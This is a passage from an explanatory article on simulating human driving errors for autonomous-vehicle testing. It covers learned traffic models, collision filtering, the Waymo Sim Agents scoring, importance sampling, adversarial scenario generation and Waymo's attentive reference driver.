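Accumulated error can also distort the traffic as a whole. If drivers are either slow or fast and have a 1% chance of switching at each step, half of them will be fast in the long run. If a model overestimates the chance of slowing down as 2% but gets the chance of speeding up right, only a third of its simulated drivers will be fast, even though none of its predictions is off by more than one percentage point.

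For *Distributionally Consistent Simulation of Naturalistic Driving Environment for Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, Yan, Feng and colleagues (2021) used about 8,200 hours of Michigan driving to count how often drivers chose each acceleration or lane change at a given speed and distance from other cars. Simulated drivers on a three-lane motorway then chose actions at random with these frequencies. The resulting distribution of speeds was far from the real one. On a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap), the mismatch was 0.786, slightly worse than the 0.755 for a calibrated Intelligent Driver Model.

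To correct it, they treated a driver's speed as a Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the current one. If *P* holds the chances of moving from each speed to each other speed, the long-run distribution of speeds *π* satisfies

$$\pi^{T}P=\pi^{T}$$

They looked for the smallest change to the tables that makes *π* equal the recorded distribution. In the example of slow and fast drivers, this change sets the chance of switching to 1.5% in each direction. Half the drivers are then fast again, although they switch more often than real drivers do. The mismatch in speed fell to 0.147.

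Yan and colleagues then ran a simple automated car through 5 million short simulations totaling about 1.2 million miles. The car had 276 accidents, compared with none in SUMO, a standard traffic simulator. They had checked the simulated traffic against real speeds, gaps and lane changes but not against real crashes, so 276 could be far too many or too few.

### Human error or model defect?

A simulated driver may run into the car in front because the model learned that people sometimes fail to brake, or because the simulation drifted into a situation unlike the training data and the model produced unrealistic driving. The two kinds of collision can look the same.

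When Wang and colleagues ran CAT-K, a leading traffic model, 3.41% of moving road users collided with something in simulations lasting about 8 seconds. A car going 30 miles an hour covers 0.067 miles in that time, so at Michigan's crash rate about one in 5 million should crash. Counting unreported bumps and allowing for the busy scenes in the dataset would raise that figure, but very unlikely by a factor of more than 100,000, so nearly all the simulated collisions must be defects in the model rather than reproduced human mistakes.

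Replaying the recordings unchanged gave a collision rate of 0.56%, which is also far too high to reflect real crashes. Most of these collisions are probably measurement errors in which the estimated outlines of two road users overlap slightly.

Some defects in learned traffic models look like human mistakes. Wang and colleagues give the example of a driver who brakes for an obstacle that the recording car's sensors can't detect. Nothing in the recording explains the braking, so a model may learn that drivers sometimes stop for no reason. The simulated driver then looks confused or distracted, although the real driver was paying attention.

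The timing of collisions can help distinguish human-like mistakes from accumulated model error. Human mistakes should cause few collisions in the first seconds, because the starting positions come from safe traffic, and then cause them at a steady rate, because drivers don't become more distracted as a simulation runs. CAT-K's abnormal behaviour became more frequent as the simulation went on, which fits accumulated error, but a nine-second simulation is too short to rule out human-like mistakes after a safe start.

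Researchers could also train the same model on more data. Defects should then become rarer, while human errors should settle at their real rate. It would also help to look at what the simulated driver does just before impact. A distracted person often brakes or swerves too late, whereas a faulty model may drive into a plainly visible car without reacting at all. (So may someone who has fallen asleep, but that should account for few crashes.)

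### Filtering the collisions

*Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* (Yan, Zou and colleagues, 2023) presents NeuralNDE, which simulates traffic at a two-lane roundabout in Ann Arbor that has the fourth-highest crash rate in Michigan. The researchers accepted that their simulated cars would crash too often and filtered out the excess crashes. Roadside sensors recorded the real traffic, and police reports from 2016 to 2020 provided the crash data.

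A network trained to imitate recorded traffic takes the last 2 seconds of movement and predicts where every vehicle will be 0.4 seconds later. Before the vehicles move, a program checks whether any two would overlap. If they would, the program either lets the crash happen, with a certain probability, or passes the predicted positions to a second network, which pushes the vehicles apart as if they repelled each other.

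Yan and colleagues set the probability of letting a crash happen in two stages. They began with a single value *p* for all crashes, ran the simulation, and multiplied *p* by the real crash rate divided by the simulated one, repeating this until the rates agreed. They then gave each crash type *j* its own probability

$$p_j = p\,\frac{r_j}{s_j}$$

where *r*ⱼ is the type's share of real crashes and *s*ⱼ its share of simulated ones. For example, let *p* be 1%. If rear-end crashes make up half of the simulated crashes but a quarter of the real ones, the program lets 0.5% of them happen.

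Over about 15,000 simulated hours, NeuralNDE produced 1.25 crashes per 10,000 kilometres, compared with 1.21 in reality. The mix of crash types also matched. Both matches mainly reflect the tuning, as with the simulator of Liu and colleagues. Crash severity and the pattern of near misses are better evidence, because the tuning did not use them. NeuralNDE came close to the real distributions of two near-miss measures: how close vehicles came to each other, and how soon one vehicle reached a spot that another had just left.

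The filter corrects the number of crashes but doesn't favor those that resemble human errors. Yan and colleagues report that the second network reduces errors such as the excess crash rate by several orders of magnitude. Suppose the imitation network alone crashes 1,000 times too often, and one in 1,000 of its collisions resembles a human error. Because the filter keeps collisions at random within each crash type, one in 1,000 of the remaining crashes would still resemble a human error, and the rest would still be defects.

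A defect can make a useful test if the crash it causes resembles a real one. Yan and colleagues show three simulated crashes beside real ones filmed at the roundabout. In one pair a driver enters without giving way, in another a car drifts into the next lane, and in the third a driver runs into a waiting car. The crashes in each pair look alike, but three chosen examples are weak evidence about the typical simulated crash.

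As with hand-built simulators, the cause of a mistake matters more once a self-driving car joins the traffic. If the car waits longer than people do at the roundabout's entrance, it may trigger more or fewer of the network's defects, but the filter's probabilities will not change in response. Yan and colleagues note that people may also drive differently around such cars. In 2025, Liu and colleagues, a team that included Yan, used their hand-built model of inattention for a larger course. They describe reproducing human driving over long periods as a significant challenge.

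### What the Waymo challenge rewards

Since 2023, the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge has ranked traffic models on a public leaderboard. Entrants receive a map and 1.1 seconds of recorded traffic. They must produce 32 simulations of the next 8 seconds for up to 128 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians.

The score measures how probable the real outcome is according to the simulations. For a car's speed, the organisers make a histogram of the simulated values and look up the probability it gives to the recorded speed. They do the same for other measures and take a weighted average:

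$$M=\sum_j w_j m_j$$

where *m*ⱼ is the result for measure *j* and *w*ⱼ its weight. Pei, Shi and Shen (2025), in *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, list ten measures for 2025. Collisions and leaving the road each had a weight of 0.25. The other eight, which include speed, acceleration, distance to the nearest road user and running red lights, shared the remaining half.

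This method gives higher scores to models whose simulations vary. A driver approaching a junction might reasonably turn or go straight on, and a model that simulates both will give some probability to whichever happened. Montali and colleagues found that 32 different simulations of a scene scored better than 32 copies of the most likely one. The score pools each car's speeds over time, so even an exact copy of the recording scores below 1. In 2023 an exact copy scored 0.722 and the best entry scored 0.645.

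The score is almost useless for measuring rare errors. The collision measure records only whether a road user collided. Since the recorded driver almost never did, a model's result is roughly the share of simulated road users who avoid a collision, and a model scores best if its drivers never crash. A model whose drivers crashed at the human rate would lose 0.25 × 1/5,000,000, or 0.00000005. The leaderboard shows only four decimal places, and simulated drivers would have to crash about 2,000 times as often as people to lose 0.0001. The published score therefore can't distinguish a model with no crashes from one with the human crash rate or a hundred times that rate.

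Montali and colleagues recognised part of this problem in the first year's entries. Several teams had added steps to remove collisions, which cuts out some of the rare events in the distribution. Montali and colleagues point out that some real drivers are distracted, and warn that deleting collisions afterwards can remove some that the tested car caused, making the car look safer than it is.

### Higher scores, similar collisions

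Closed-loop fine-tuning addresses accumulated error. The model drives for itself, and at each step the training program picks whichever of the model's most likely moves ends closest to the recording. Training on these paths teaches the model to recover from its own deviations. Pei and colleagues applied this to the SMART model, then added reinforcement learning using the realism score as the reward.

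SMART-R1 ranked first when it was submitted in 2025, scoring 0.7858 against 0.7814 for the original SMART. The collision measure rose from 0.9693 to 0.9702 with closed-loop fine-tuning and to 0.9709 in the final version. After weighting, fewer collisions account for only about a tenth of the total improvement.

Wang and colleagues' results from 2026 count collisions among all moving road users:

| | Road users that collide | Scenes with a collision |
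|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic, replayed | 0.56% | 5.2% |
| GUMP | 4.06% | 36.3% |
| SMART | 3.13% | 15.1% |
| CAT-K (closed-loop fine-tuning) | 3.41% | 15.7% |
| R1Sim (reinforcement learning) | 3.36% | 15.5% |
| CAT-K with CRAFT | 2.46% | 10.8% |

Neither kind of further training reduced collisions below SMART's level here. But among the road users that the Waymo challenge scores, 4.7% collided under CAT-K, compared with 5.5% under SMART.

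Wang and colleagues' own method, CRAFT, has a model simulate the same scene many times, labels the behaviour as normal or abnormal using rules about safety and traffic law, and trains an evaluator to predict the labels. During later simulations, the evaluator raises the probability of more normal moves. CRAFT cut the share of scenes with a collision by 31%, but it also lowered the realism score from about 0.765 to 0.719.

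Wang and colleagues attribute the fall to the way the score rewards behaviour close to the recordings, including stops that make no sense in the simulated scene. Reduced variety among the simulated paths may be another reason. With CAT-K alone, simulated paths were on average 3.9 metres from the recorded ones, and the best attempt came within 2.0 metres. With CRAFT, the average was 3.5 metres and the best attempt 3.3 metres, which suggests that its attempts were nearly identical. CRAFT is also poorly suited to producing careless drivers, because its rules label every collision as abnormal and so discourage human errors along with defects.

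Self-play, in which copies of a driving program learn by practising in traffic with one another, is even less likely to reproduce human error. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) evaluates these programs by whether they reach their destinations without colliding or leaving the road, on the assumption that people almost never do either. Programs that meet this standard are reliable, so a tester would still have to add careless lapses by hand.

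A high realism score is still useful to such a tester, because the harm a lapse does depends on how everyone else drives. To reward realistic lapses, the challenge would need recordings that contain more of them, and Montali and colleagues suggest searching driving data for close calls and collisions. If a tenth of the recorded road users crashed, a model whose drivers never crashed would lose about 0.025 from its score, more than five times SMART-R1's gain over SMART. Entrants would then have a reason to learn when people fail to brake, but they couldn't learn how often it happens from recordings the organisers had chosen for their crashes.

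## How can tests reach rare mistakes without making them unrealistic?

Testing a good car is slow in a simulator whose drivers make mistakes as often as real people do. If the car crashes at the rate people do in Michigan, 3 times per million miles, a tester has to simulate about 33 million miles to see 100 crashes, and almost all of that driving is uneventful. Testers would like to skip to the dangerous moments, but a program that looks only for those soon produces drivers who behave unlike anyone on a real road. A tester who skips the uneventful miles can also lose track of how rare a crash was.

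### Three ways to choose a scenario

A tester can simulate a pedestrian crossing in front of a self-driving car by sampling the pedestrian's behavior from the naturalistic distribution, meaning that each behavior occurs as often as it does among real pedestrians. In most runs the pedestrian looks and waits, but once in many thousands of runs she steps out while reading a message. The share of runs that end in a collision estimates the car's failure rate without any correction.

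Adversarial search ignores how often people behave in a given way. An algorithm varies a pedestrian's path, measures how close the car comes to hitting her, and keeps the variations that bring it closer. This finds collisions quickly, but the pedestrian may sprint out at the exact moment when the car can't stop, then change direction when it swerves, which a careless person doesn't do. The share of runs that end in a collision also depends as much on how well the algorithm searches as on how badly the car drives.

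A compromise is to search for collisions among plausible paths only. Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, give a general form of the problem:

$$\delta^*=\arg\max_{\delta}\, J(\tau+\delta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \tau+\delta\in\mathcal{T}_{\text{valid}}$$

Here *τ* is a path from a recording, *δ* is the change the algorithm makes to it, and *J* measures how well the new path serves the tester's aims, mainly making the tested car fail. The new path must belong to a set of valid paths. If that set excludes only physically impossible paths, it still includes the sprinting pedestrian's.

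### The most likely way to fail

Adaptive stress testing, one of the methods that Corso and colleagues survey, uses probability itself as the measure of plausibility. It looks for the most likely course of events that ends in failure. If people take actions *u*₀, *u*₁ and so on in situations *s*₀, *s*₁ and so on, the probability of the whole course is the product of the probabilities of the actions. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the search becomes

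$$\max_{u_0,\dots,u_T}\ \sum_{k=0}^{T}\log p(u_k\mid s_k)\quad\text{subject to the system failing}$$

In practice, the search program, often a reinforcement learner, receives a small penalty for each unlikely action and a large one if the run ends safely. Suppose the car hits the pedestrian if she takes three odd actions in a row, each with a probability of 1 in 10, or if she makes one lapse with a probability of 1 in 100. The search settles on the lapse, because the probability of all three odd actions is only 1 in 1,000.

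An engineer can use the result directly because it is a specific chain of events to prevent, but it isn't a failure rate. Suppose car A fails in only one course of events, with a probability of 1 in 100,000, while car B fails in 1,000 different courses, each with a probability of 1 in a million. Car A's most likely failure is ten times as probable as any of car B's, yet car B fails 100 times as often. The probability of a single course also depends on the simulator's level of detail. If a programmer divides each range of walking speeds into ten narrower ones, each course becomes far less probable, even though the pedestrians' walking speeds haven't changed.

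### Testing an error more often than it occurs

Importance sampling does give a failure rate. It starts from the average in the first section, the sum of *p(x)F(x)* over all courses of behaviour *x*, where *p* is the natural probability and *F* the chance of failure. The tester picks another distribution, *q*, in which errors are common, and multiplies and divides by it:

$$\bar F=\sum_x p(x)F(x)=\sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,F(x)$$

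The right-hand side is also an average, but over behaviour drawn from *q*. The tester can therefore run simulations in which people err often, multiply each result by the weight *w = p/q*, and average the products. This average accounts for every failure only if *q* gives nonzero probability to every naturally occurring behaviour that can cause a failure.

Suppose drivers make a certain error in 1 of every 10,000 runs, and the tested car crashes in 20% of the runs with that error. The true rate of these crashes is 0.0001 × 0.2, or 2 in 100,000. The tester raises the error's probability to 1 in 10, so she gives each run with the error a weight of 0.0001/0.1, or 0.001. In 1,000 runs, she should see about 100 errors and 20 crashes. Her estimate of the crash rate is then 20 × 0.001/1,000, which is also 2 in 100,000.

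To see how much work this saves, write *c* for the chance that a run ends in a crash. All the crashes have the same weight, so the weight cancels out of the relative standard error (the standard error divided by the estimate), which after *n* runs is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-c}{c\,n}}$$

For this to be 10%, *n* has to be 100(1 − *c*)/*c*.

| | Natural frequency | Raised frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with the error | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 |
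| Runs with a crash | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 50 |
| Weight of each crash | 1 | 0.001 |
| Runs for a 10% relative standard error | about 5 million | about 4,900 |
| Crashes in those runs | about 100 | about 98 |

The tester needs about 100 crashes either way, but gets them a thousand times faster.

### What more runs can't correct

Now suppose the error really occurs in 3 of every 10,000 runs. The true crash rate is 6 in 100,000, but the tester still gives each crash a weight of 0.001 and so still gets 2 in 100,000. The estimate is a third of the true rate, and more runs only make it converge more tightly on the wrong number. Once somebody has measured the error properly, the tester can correct the estimate without new runs by changing the weight to 0.003 and recalculating.

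Errors in a car's estimated crash rate matter more when the estimate is close to the highest acceptable rate. If the estimate is 1,000 times the human rate, the car is unfit for the road even if the estimate is off by a factor of three. If the estimate is half the human rate, the same error could mean that the car crashes 1.5 times as often as a human driver.

A failure that the tester didn't anticipate causes a subtler problem. Suppose the car also crashes in 1 of every 100,000 runs in which nobody makes the error, so the true rate is 3 in 100,000. There is about a 96% chance that no such crash occurs in 4,900 runs. The tester then reports 2 in 100,000, which is a third too low, with a standard error that still appears to be 10%. In the remaining 4% of cases, such a crash occurs, with a weight of about 1.1, and raises the estimate to roughly eight times the true value. The estimate is unbiased,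 meaning that its average over many repetitions would be correct, but a tester usually runs the test once.

### Changing one driver at a time

On a real road, many drivers make a decision every second, and the weight of a run is the product of the weights of all the decisions the tester has altered. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, counted about 350 to 380 manoeuvres by vehicles near the tested car in every simulated mile. If altering one decision increased the number of runs needed by 5%, altering six would increase it by about a third, and altering 350 would multiply it by about 26 million. Their Naturalistic and Adversarial Driving Environment therefore alters the behaviour of very few drivers. They justify this with American records from 2018, in which crashes involving one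 or two vehicles accounted for 91.5% of traffic deaths.

The method starts from simulated motorway traffic in which drivers choose among 33 actions (a lane change to either side or one of 31 accelerations) with frequencies taken from recordings. Once a second, the program calculates the criticality of everything each nearby driver might do:

$$V(u)=p(u\mid s)\times P(\text{crash}\mid s,u)$$

An action is critical if it is both reasonably common and likely to lead to a crash with the tested car. The program scores how critical each driver's possible actions are, and most score zero. It adds up each driver's scores to get a total, *C*, and changes the behaviour of the driver with the highest total. If every total is zero, it changes nobody's behaviour in that second.

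For the chosen driver, the program replaces the natural probabilities with a mixture:

$$q(u)=\varepsilon\,p(u\mid s)+(1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{V(u)}{C}$$

The driver acts naturally with probability *ε*, and otherwise the program picks an action with probability proportional to its criticality. The program then records the weight *p/q* for the action. In the following invented example, *ε* is 0.5.

| The chosen driver | Natural probability | Chance of a crash | Criticality | New probability | Weight |
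|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts in | 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.0002 | 0.334 | 0.003 |
| Brakes hard | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.172 | 0.058 |
| Does anything else | 0.989 | 0 | 0 | 0.495 | 2 |

Cutting in now happens in a third of such moments instead of one in a thousand. Hard braking is naturally ten times as common as cutting in, but it gets half as much of the extra probability because it rarely causes a crash.

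The program can't see how the tested car makes decisions, so it estimates the chance of a crash using a stand-in for the car, built from the Intelligent Driver Model and a standard lane-changing model. A poor stand-in doesn't bias the result, because *ε* is above zero, which keeps every natural action possible. But it does make unanticipated crashes like the one in the example more likely.

Feng and colleagues tested two driving programs in runs of 400 metres. One resembled the stand-in, and the other had learned to drive by reinforcement learning. To estimate the crash rate to within about 30%, the first needed 87,400 runs in altered traffic, compared with 44 million in natural traffic, or about 500 times fewer. The second needed 23,200 instead of 141 million, or about 6,000 times fewer. The second program crashed in 4.6% of its runs in altered traffic, but after weighting, the rates of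 all five types of crash matched those in natural traffic. This is reassuring because the second program drove more aggressively than the first, and so was less like the stand-in.

### Learning when to interfere

In the example, each critical moment in which the chosen driver behaves normally doubles the run's weight. Feng and colleagues altered about six manoeuvres a mile, so a 400-metre run contained one or two such moments. A 25-kilometre trip would contain 80 to 100, and the weights would become too uneven to be useful.

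The 2023 follow-up by Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, uses a neural network to set the probability that the chosen driver makes the dangerous move. The network can leave the natural probabilities nearly unchanged at moments that look risky but seldom lead to a crash. In training, it receives a penalty for each crash, and the penalty grows with the crash's weight. A crash has a large weight when the altered traffic made it too rare, so the network learns to change the probabilities at the moments that actually lead to crashes.

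Such training normally fails because very few moments in traffic carry any risk of a crash. The researchers dropped the safe moments and joined up the rest. In one experiment this removed 99.3% of the time steps, and the network then learned a task on which ordinary reinforcement learning had made no progress.

For 25-kilometre trips, the trained traffic cut the number of tests from 1.7 million to 1,800. The researchers also drove a real Lincoln with the Autoware driving software on two test tracks among virtual cars. They needed 156 runs on one track and 117 on the other, while natural traffic would have needed more than 20 million on each. In one version of the training, the network learned from traffic that it was itself changing. Crashes became more frequent during training, but the finished test underestimated the car's crash rate, so the number of crashes produced is not a reliable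 way to judge the method.

### What 3,500 laps found

Liu and colleagues used the same approach to estimate Autoware.Universe's crash rate, taking the natural probabilities from their model of inattentive drivers. Their paper prints the altered distribution as *q = εV/C* with *ε* = 3,000, which can't be right because *V/C* already adds up to 1 over a driver's possible actions, so these probabilities would add up to 3,000. The paper's text instead describes a weighted average, as in the 2021 formula, for which Feng and colleagues tried values of *ε* from 0.1 to 0.5.

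The paper's simulation settings use a different rule, which works. The program multiplies the natural probability of each predicted type of collision by 3,000, up to a limit of 0.1 at junctions and 0.01 elsewhere. A lapse with a natural probability of 1 in 100,000 would occur 3 times in 100 at a junction, with a weight of 1/3,000. At a roundabout, it would reach the limit of 1 in 100, with a weight of 1/1,000. The limits keep the mix of crash locations balanced.

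Autoware drove about 3,500 laps of the simulated course, each ending when it crashed or completed the lap. Weighting the crashes gave the rate reported earlier, 3.01 per thousand miles. At that rate, natural traffic would have produced 100 crashes in about 33,000 miles. Importance sampling was therefore only a convenience here, but it would be close to necessary for a car that crashes as rarely as a human driver.

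The laps also revealed faults that the tester had not been looking for:

- At a small roundabout, another vehicle edged into Autoware's path as it entered. Autoware planned a way around it and then stayed stuck where it was. This happened only when the two vehicles were in a particular relative position. The developers fixed the fault after Liu and colleagues reported it.
- When Autoware had priority, it didn't slow for a driver who was plainly not going to give way, and reacted only once the other vehicle was in its path. This caused several crashes.
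- While turning left on a green light, Autoware stopped in the middle of a junction for a car that was approaching a red light. Its predictions took no account of traffic lights, a limitation that its manual acknowledges.

The separate scenario tests suggest the same weakness over priority. Autoware passed all 40 cases in which it joined a roundabout, but collided in 55 of the 74 in which another vehicle joined in front of it. It stopped for pedestrians in all 50 cases at a marked crossing, but hit them in 26 of 33 cases elsewhere. Autoware seems to rely on others to follow the rules, so it is likely to do badly among careless people.

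Liu and colleagues excluded laps in which Autoware got stuck from the crash rate, although an inattentive driver might run into a car stopped in a roundabout. They also gave Autoware the true positions of all vehicles, so the rate includes no crashes caused by Autoware failing to detect a vehicle.

### How a search for crashes loses realism

In one of the 2023 experiments, Feng and colleagues gave a network control of the eight vehicles nearest the tested car and rewarded it only for crashes. In one run, three of the vehicles boxed the car in together until it crashed, which is unrealistic because distracted drivers don't coordinate. Nie and colleagues describe searches that produced vehicles spinning on the spot or making physically impossible turns to intercept the tested car.

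Nie and colleagues also measured the loss of realism. They ran several search methods on scenes from the Waymo recordings and scored each attacking vehicle for implausible behaviour and for crossing lines it shouldn't. The methods included their own, SAGE, and two earlier ones, CAT and SEAL, which choose among paths proposed by a traffic model.

| | Success against a replayed car | Success against a car that reacts | Behaviour penalty | Line-crossing penalty |
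|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAT | 94.9% | 30.3% | 8.9 | 9.1 |
| SEAL | 63.9% | 31.4% | 3.0 | 11.6 |
| SAGE, fully adversarial | 76.2% | 28.4% | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| SAGE, halfway | 50.4% | 13.7% | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| SAGE, fully realistic | 16.3% | 11.2% | 0.3 | 0.9 |

(The penalties are those against the replayed car.)

CAT has a clear lead over SAGE against a car that only follows its recorded path, but it leads by only two percentage points against a car that reacts. Much of CAT's gain from unrealistic driving seems to have come from hitting a car that couldn't get out of the way.

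SAGE starts from a model of normal traffic and trains two copies of it, one that favours danger and one that favours realism. In both, any path that breaks the rules of the map ranks below any path that keeps them, however dangerous it is. A tester can then blend the two copies by averaging their internal parameters:

$$\theta(\lambda)=(1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{realistic}}+\lambda\,\theta_{\text{adversarial}}$$

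Raising *λ* from 0 to 1 makes the traffic steadily more dangerous without any new training. This helps testers find the point where a car starts to fail, but *λ* is not a probability. If a car copes up to 0.6 and fails above it, testers can't calculate a crash rate from that result, because nobody knows how many real drivers behave like the simulated ones at 0.6.

The scores also measure only whether each path is realistic, not whether the paths as a group resemble real traffic. Each path SAGE generates looks plausible, but at the fully adversarial setting its accelerations as a group were further from those in real traffic than CAT's. Nie and colleagues attribute this to SAGE finding rare but coherent behaviour. That may be true, and it means a tester can't treat the generated traffic as a sample of what the car will meet.

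### Limiting the attack to avoidable collisions

*AuthSim* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) rewards attacking vehicles for entering a zone where the tested car can still avoid a collision if it reacts promptly. Suppose the tested car can brake at 4 m/s² and is travelling at 30 m/s when another car cuts in at 20 m/s. Even if the tested car brakes instantly, the gap shrinks by 10²/(2 × 4), or 12.5 metres, before the speeds match, so a cut-in closer than that makes a collision certain. If it takes 0.3 seconds to react, during which it may still be accelerating at 2 m/s², it needs about 17 metres. *AuthSim* steers its attackers towards gaps between these two distances.

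AuthSim produced 287 collisions in 1,000 scenarios, and Yang and colleagues counted 94.1% of those collisions as valid tests. For four other methods, the share ranged from 60.4% to 76.6%, and the Naturalistic and Adversarial Driving Environment had the lowest. In AuthSim's lane-change collisions, the other car cut in 7.2 metres ahead on average, and the impact followed 0.75 seconds later. The corresponding figures for the Naturalistic and Adversarial Driving Environment were 5.7 metres and 0.53 seconds.

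A collision counted as valid if the tested car ran into the other vehicle and as invalid if the other vehicle ran into it. This rule excludes deliberate ramming, but it also excludes inattentive drivers who hit a self-driving car from behind, perhaps because it braked for no good reason. 0.75 seconds is still less time than an attentive person usually needs to start braking. The comparison with the Naturalistic and Adversarial Driving Environment is a little unfair because it counts every collision equally, while that method gives a tiny weight to contrived collisions that hardly ever occur naturally, so they barely affect its estimate. AuthSim doesn't weight collisions or estimate a crash rate.

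*OnCue* (Ma, Song and colleagues, 2026) controls time instead of distance. In its scenarios, a pedestrian, cyclist or car emerges from behind something, and the tester sets when the hazard becomes visible and when it would reach a reference car driving the same route. The time between the two is the reaction window. A moving hazard follows this schedule whatever the tested car does, so it behaves like someone who hasn't noticed the car rather than someone trying to collide with it.

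OnCue matched the requested window to within 0.2 seconds in 92.8% of comparable requests, against 42.1% for the best of five adapted adversarial generators. OnCue's vehicles crossed the edge of the road in 3.9% of cases, and the other generators' vehicles did so in 20% to 43%. Vehicles from SAGE, one of those generators, left the road in 38.5% of cases at its fully adversarial setting, despite SAGE's good map scores in its own paper. A generator's realism evidently depends on the starting positions it gets. The comparison favours OnCue because it used only requests that OnCue had already met. Over all vehicle requests with a workable starting position, OnCue matched 40.2% and the best other generator matched 27.3%.

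For each scenario, a separate program tries up to 1,316 combinations of braking, accelerating and steering to see whether any would have avoided the collision. It then labels the scenario by whether the car could have avoided the collision after the hazard appeared or only by seeing it earlier. Of the 56 collisions that happened only when the hazard was hidden at first, 35 were avoidable even after it appeared, which points to a fault in the driving program and not just the obstructed view.

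Varying the window also suggested that one driving program, LatentDriver, had avoided some collisions by luck. As the window grew from 1 to 3 seconds, another program's collision rate with cyclists fell from 59.1% to 5.5%, but LatentDriver's rose. In many of the short-window cases, LatentDriver seems to have been travelling fast enough to pass before the cyclist arrived. Testing only a single short window would have made this look like good reactions.

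The other traffic in OnCue replays recordings, so it can't respond. In the comparison, nearly half of OnCue's generated vehicles touched another road user on the way. A tester still has to find out how often people step out with 1 second to spare and how often with 3 seconds.

### Starting from real crashes

Tests can also keep dangerous behaviour plausible by copying it from people who have crashed. For *RCG*, Stoler, Yang and colleagues (2025) went through about 1,000 surveillance videos of accidents and extracted the paths of 385 road users in roughly 144 crashes. They labelled what each person did and whether it made the crash more or less likely.

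Stoler and colleagues labelled 117 unsafe actions in the videos, of which 83 were failures to react at all, 20 were swerves and 14 were braking. An adversarial search tends instead to find a driver who does something dramatic at the worst moment. The videos fit the human error models, in which a careless driver carries on as if nothing were there. But the videos aren't a representative sample, because the researchers left out unavoidable collisions and chose cases with subtle or reactive behaviour.

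They used the crashes to refine a neural network that had already learned from ordinary traffic to tell safe behaviour from unsafe. Existing generators, including CAT and SEAL, propose many paths for an attacking vehicle. The new version picks the path that most resembles real unsafe behaviour in that situation, rather than the one that comes closest to a collision. Driving programs trained against these attackers had success rates 9.2% higher on average across seven evaluation settings. This is good evidence that the scenarios are useful for training, but only indirect evidence that they are realistic, because driving programs can also learn from unrealistic opponents.

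### How much testing is enough?

With importance sampling, a tester can stop estimating the crash rate once the standard error is small enough. There is no comparable stopping rule for coverage. For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who develop or test self-driving systems at nine companies in six countries. The companies measure collisions, scenario coverage, fault rates and human interventions, among other things, and use simulation for rare or hazardous situations. The interviewees had different criteria for deciding when a stage of testing was complete. Song and colleagues conclude that determining whether the evidence is comprehensive and convincing enough remains an important gap. The sample is small, and the researchers recruited seven of the nine through their own contacts, but if companies had solved this problem, someone in the group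 would probably have known.

Testers could roughly estimate the chance that the next crash will be of a new kind. They would sort the crashes from natural traffic into kinds, count the kinds that have occurred exactly once, and divide that count by the total number of crashes. If 12 of 100 crashes are the only ones of their kind, the chance is about 12%, which is a reason to continue testing. The estimate depends on how finely the crashes are sorted, and with importance sampling the calculation would also have to take the weights into account. It covers only mistakes that the simulated drivers can make. To find others, the companies still rely on testing on public roads, where the people Song and colleagues interviewed expect to meet situations that their simulations don't represent well enough.

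## Which human mistakes must a system be expected to handle?

If a simulated pedestrian steps out 3 metres in front of a car doing 30 miles an hour, the car will hit her whatever software is driving. Her mistake may be realistic, and the collision belongs in an estimate of the car's crash rate, but it doesn't show that the car drove badly. Before using simulated errors in a pass-or-fail test, the tester has to decide which collisions a good driver would have avoided.

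### Collisions that no driver could avoid

Counting unavoidable collisions in a failure rate can hide differences between cars. Suppose two cars each face the same 1,000 simulated errors, 400 of which make a collision unavoidable. Car A collides 440 times and car B 480 times, so their failure rates are 44% and 48%. In the 600 cases where a collision is avoidable, A collides 40 times and B 80 times. Adding more unavoidable cases would bring the overall rates closer together even if both cars drove exactly as before.

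Whether a collision is avoidable depends on who is driving. If testers judge this by the tested car's own abilities, a car with slow software gets an easier test. They therefore use a reference driver, a model of a competent, attentive human whose performance sets the standard. In their survey of driver models, Wang and colleagues interpret "careful" as recognising risks in time and "competent" as driving well in an emergency. Dangerous cars would pass the test if the reference driver noticed risks too late, and the test would favour cars that hardly move if it were too cautious.

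### Waymo's attentive driver

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how Waymo compares its cars with a reference driver called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". NIEON is never drunk or sleepy and is always watching the hazard. Kusano and colleagues point out that no human driver performs at this level, because everybody looks away from the road some of the time.

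The reference driver's response time depends on the situation. In four driving-simulator studies in which the car ahead braked, average response times ranged from 1.04 to 3.16 seconds, largely because the starting distance between the cars and how hard the lead car braked varied. A fixed reaction time would make the reference driver too slow in sudden emergencies and too quick in gradual ones.

Waymo's researchers start the clock at the first surprising sign of danger. Brake lights on a car approaching a red light are no surprise, but brake lights on an empty motorway are. The clock for the "ramp-up time" stops when the danger has become clear. For a braking car ahead, they put this at the moment when its image on the driver's retina is growing by 0.05 radians per second. They marked these moments by hand in 36 rear-end crashes and near-crashes from the SHRP2 recordings, leaving out drivers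 who had looked away or were drowsy. The best-fitting line was

$$T_{\text{response}} = 0.63 + 0.47\,T_{\text{ramp-up}}$$

with both times in seconds. The response time includes moving the foot to the brake.

In the earlier example, two cars travel at 15 m/s, 20 metres apart, and the leader brakes at 6 m/s². If the leader is 1.8 metres wide, its image reaches the threshold after about 1.17 seconds. NIEON then responds 1.18 seconds after the leader starts to brake. Any delay under 1.33 seconds avoids the crash, so the following car stops about 2.3 metres short of the leader.

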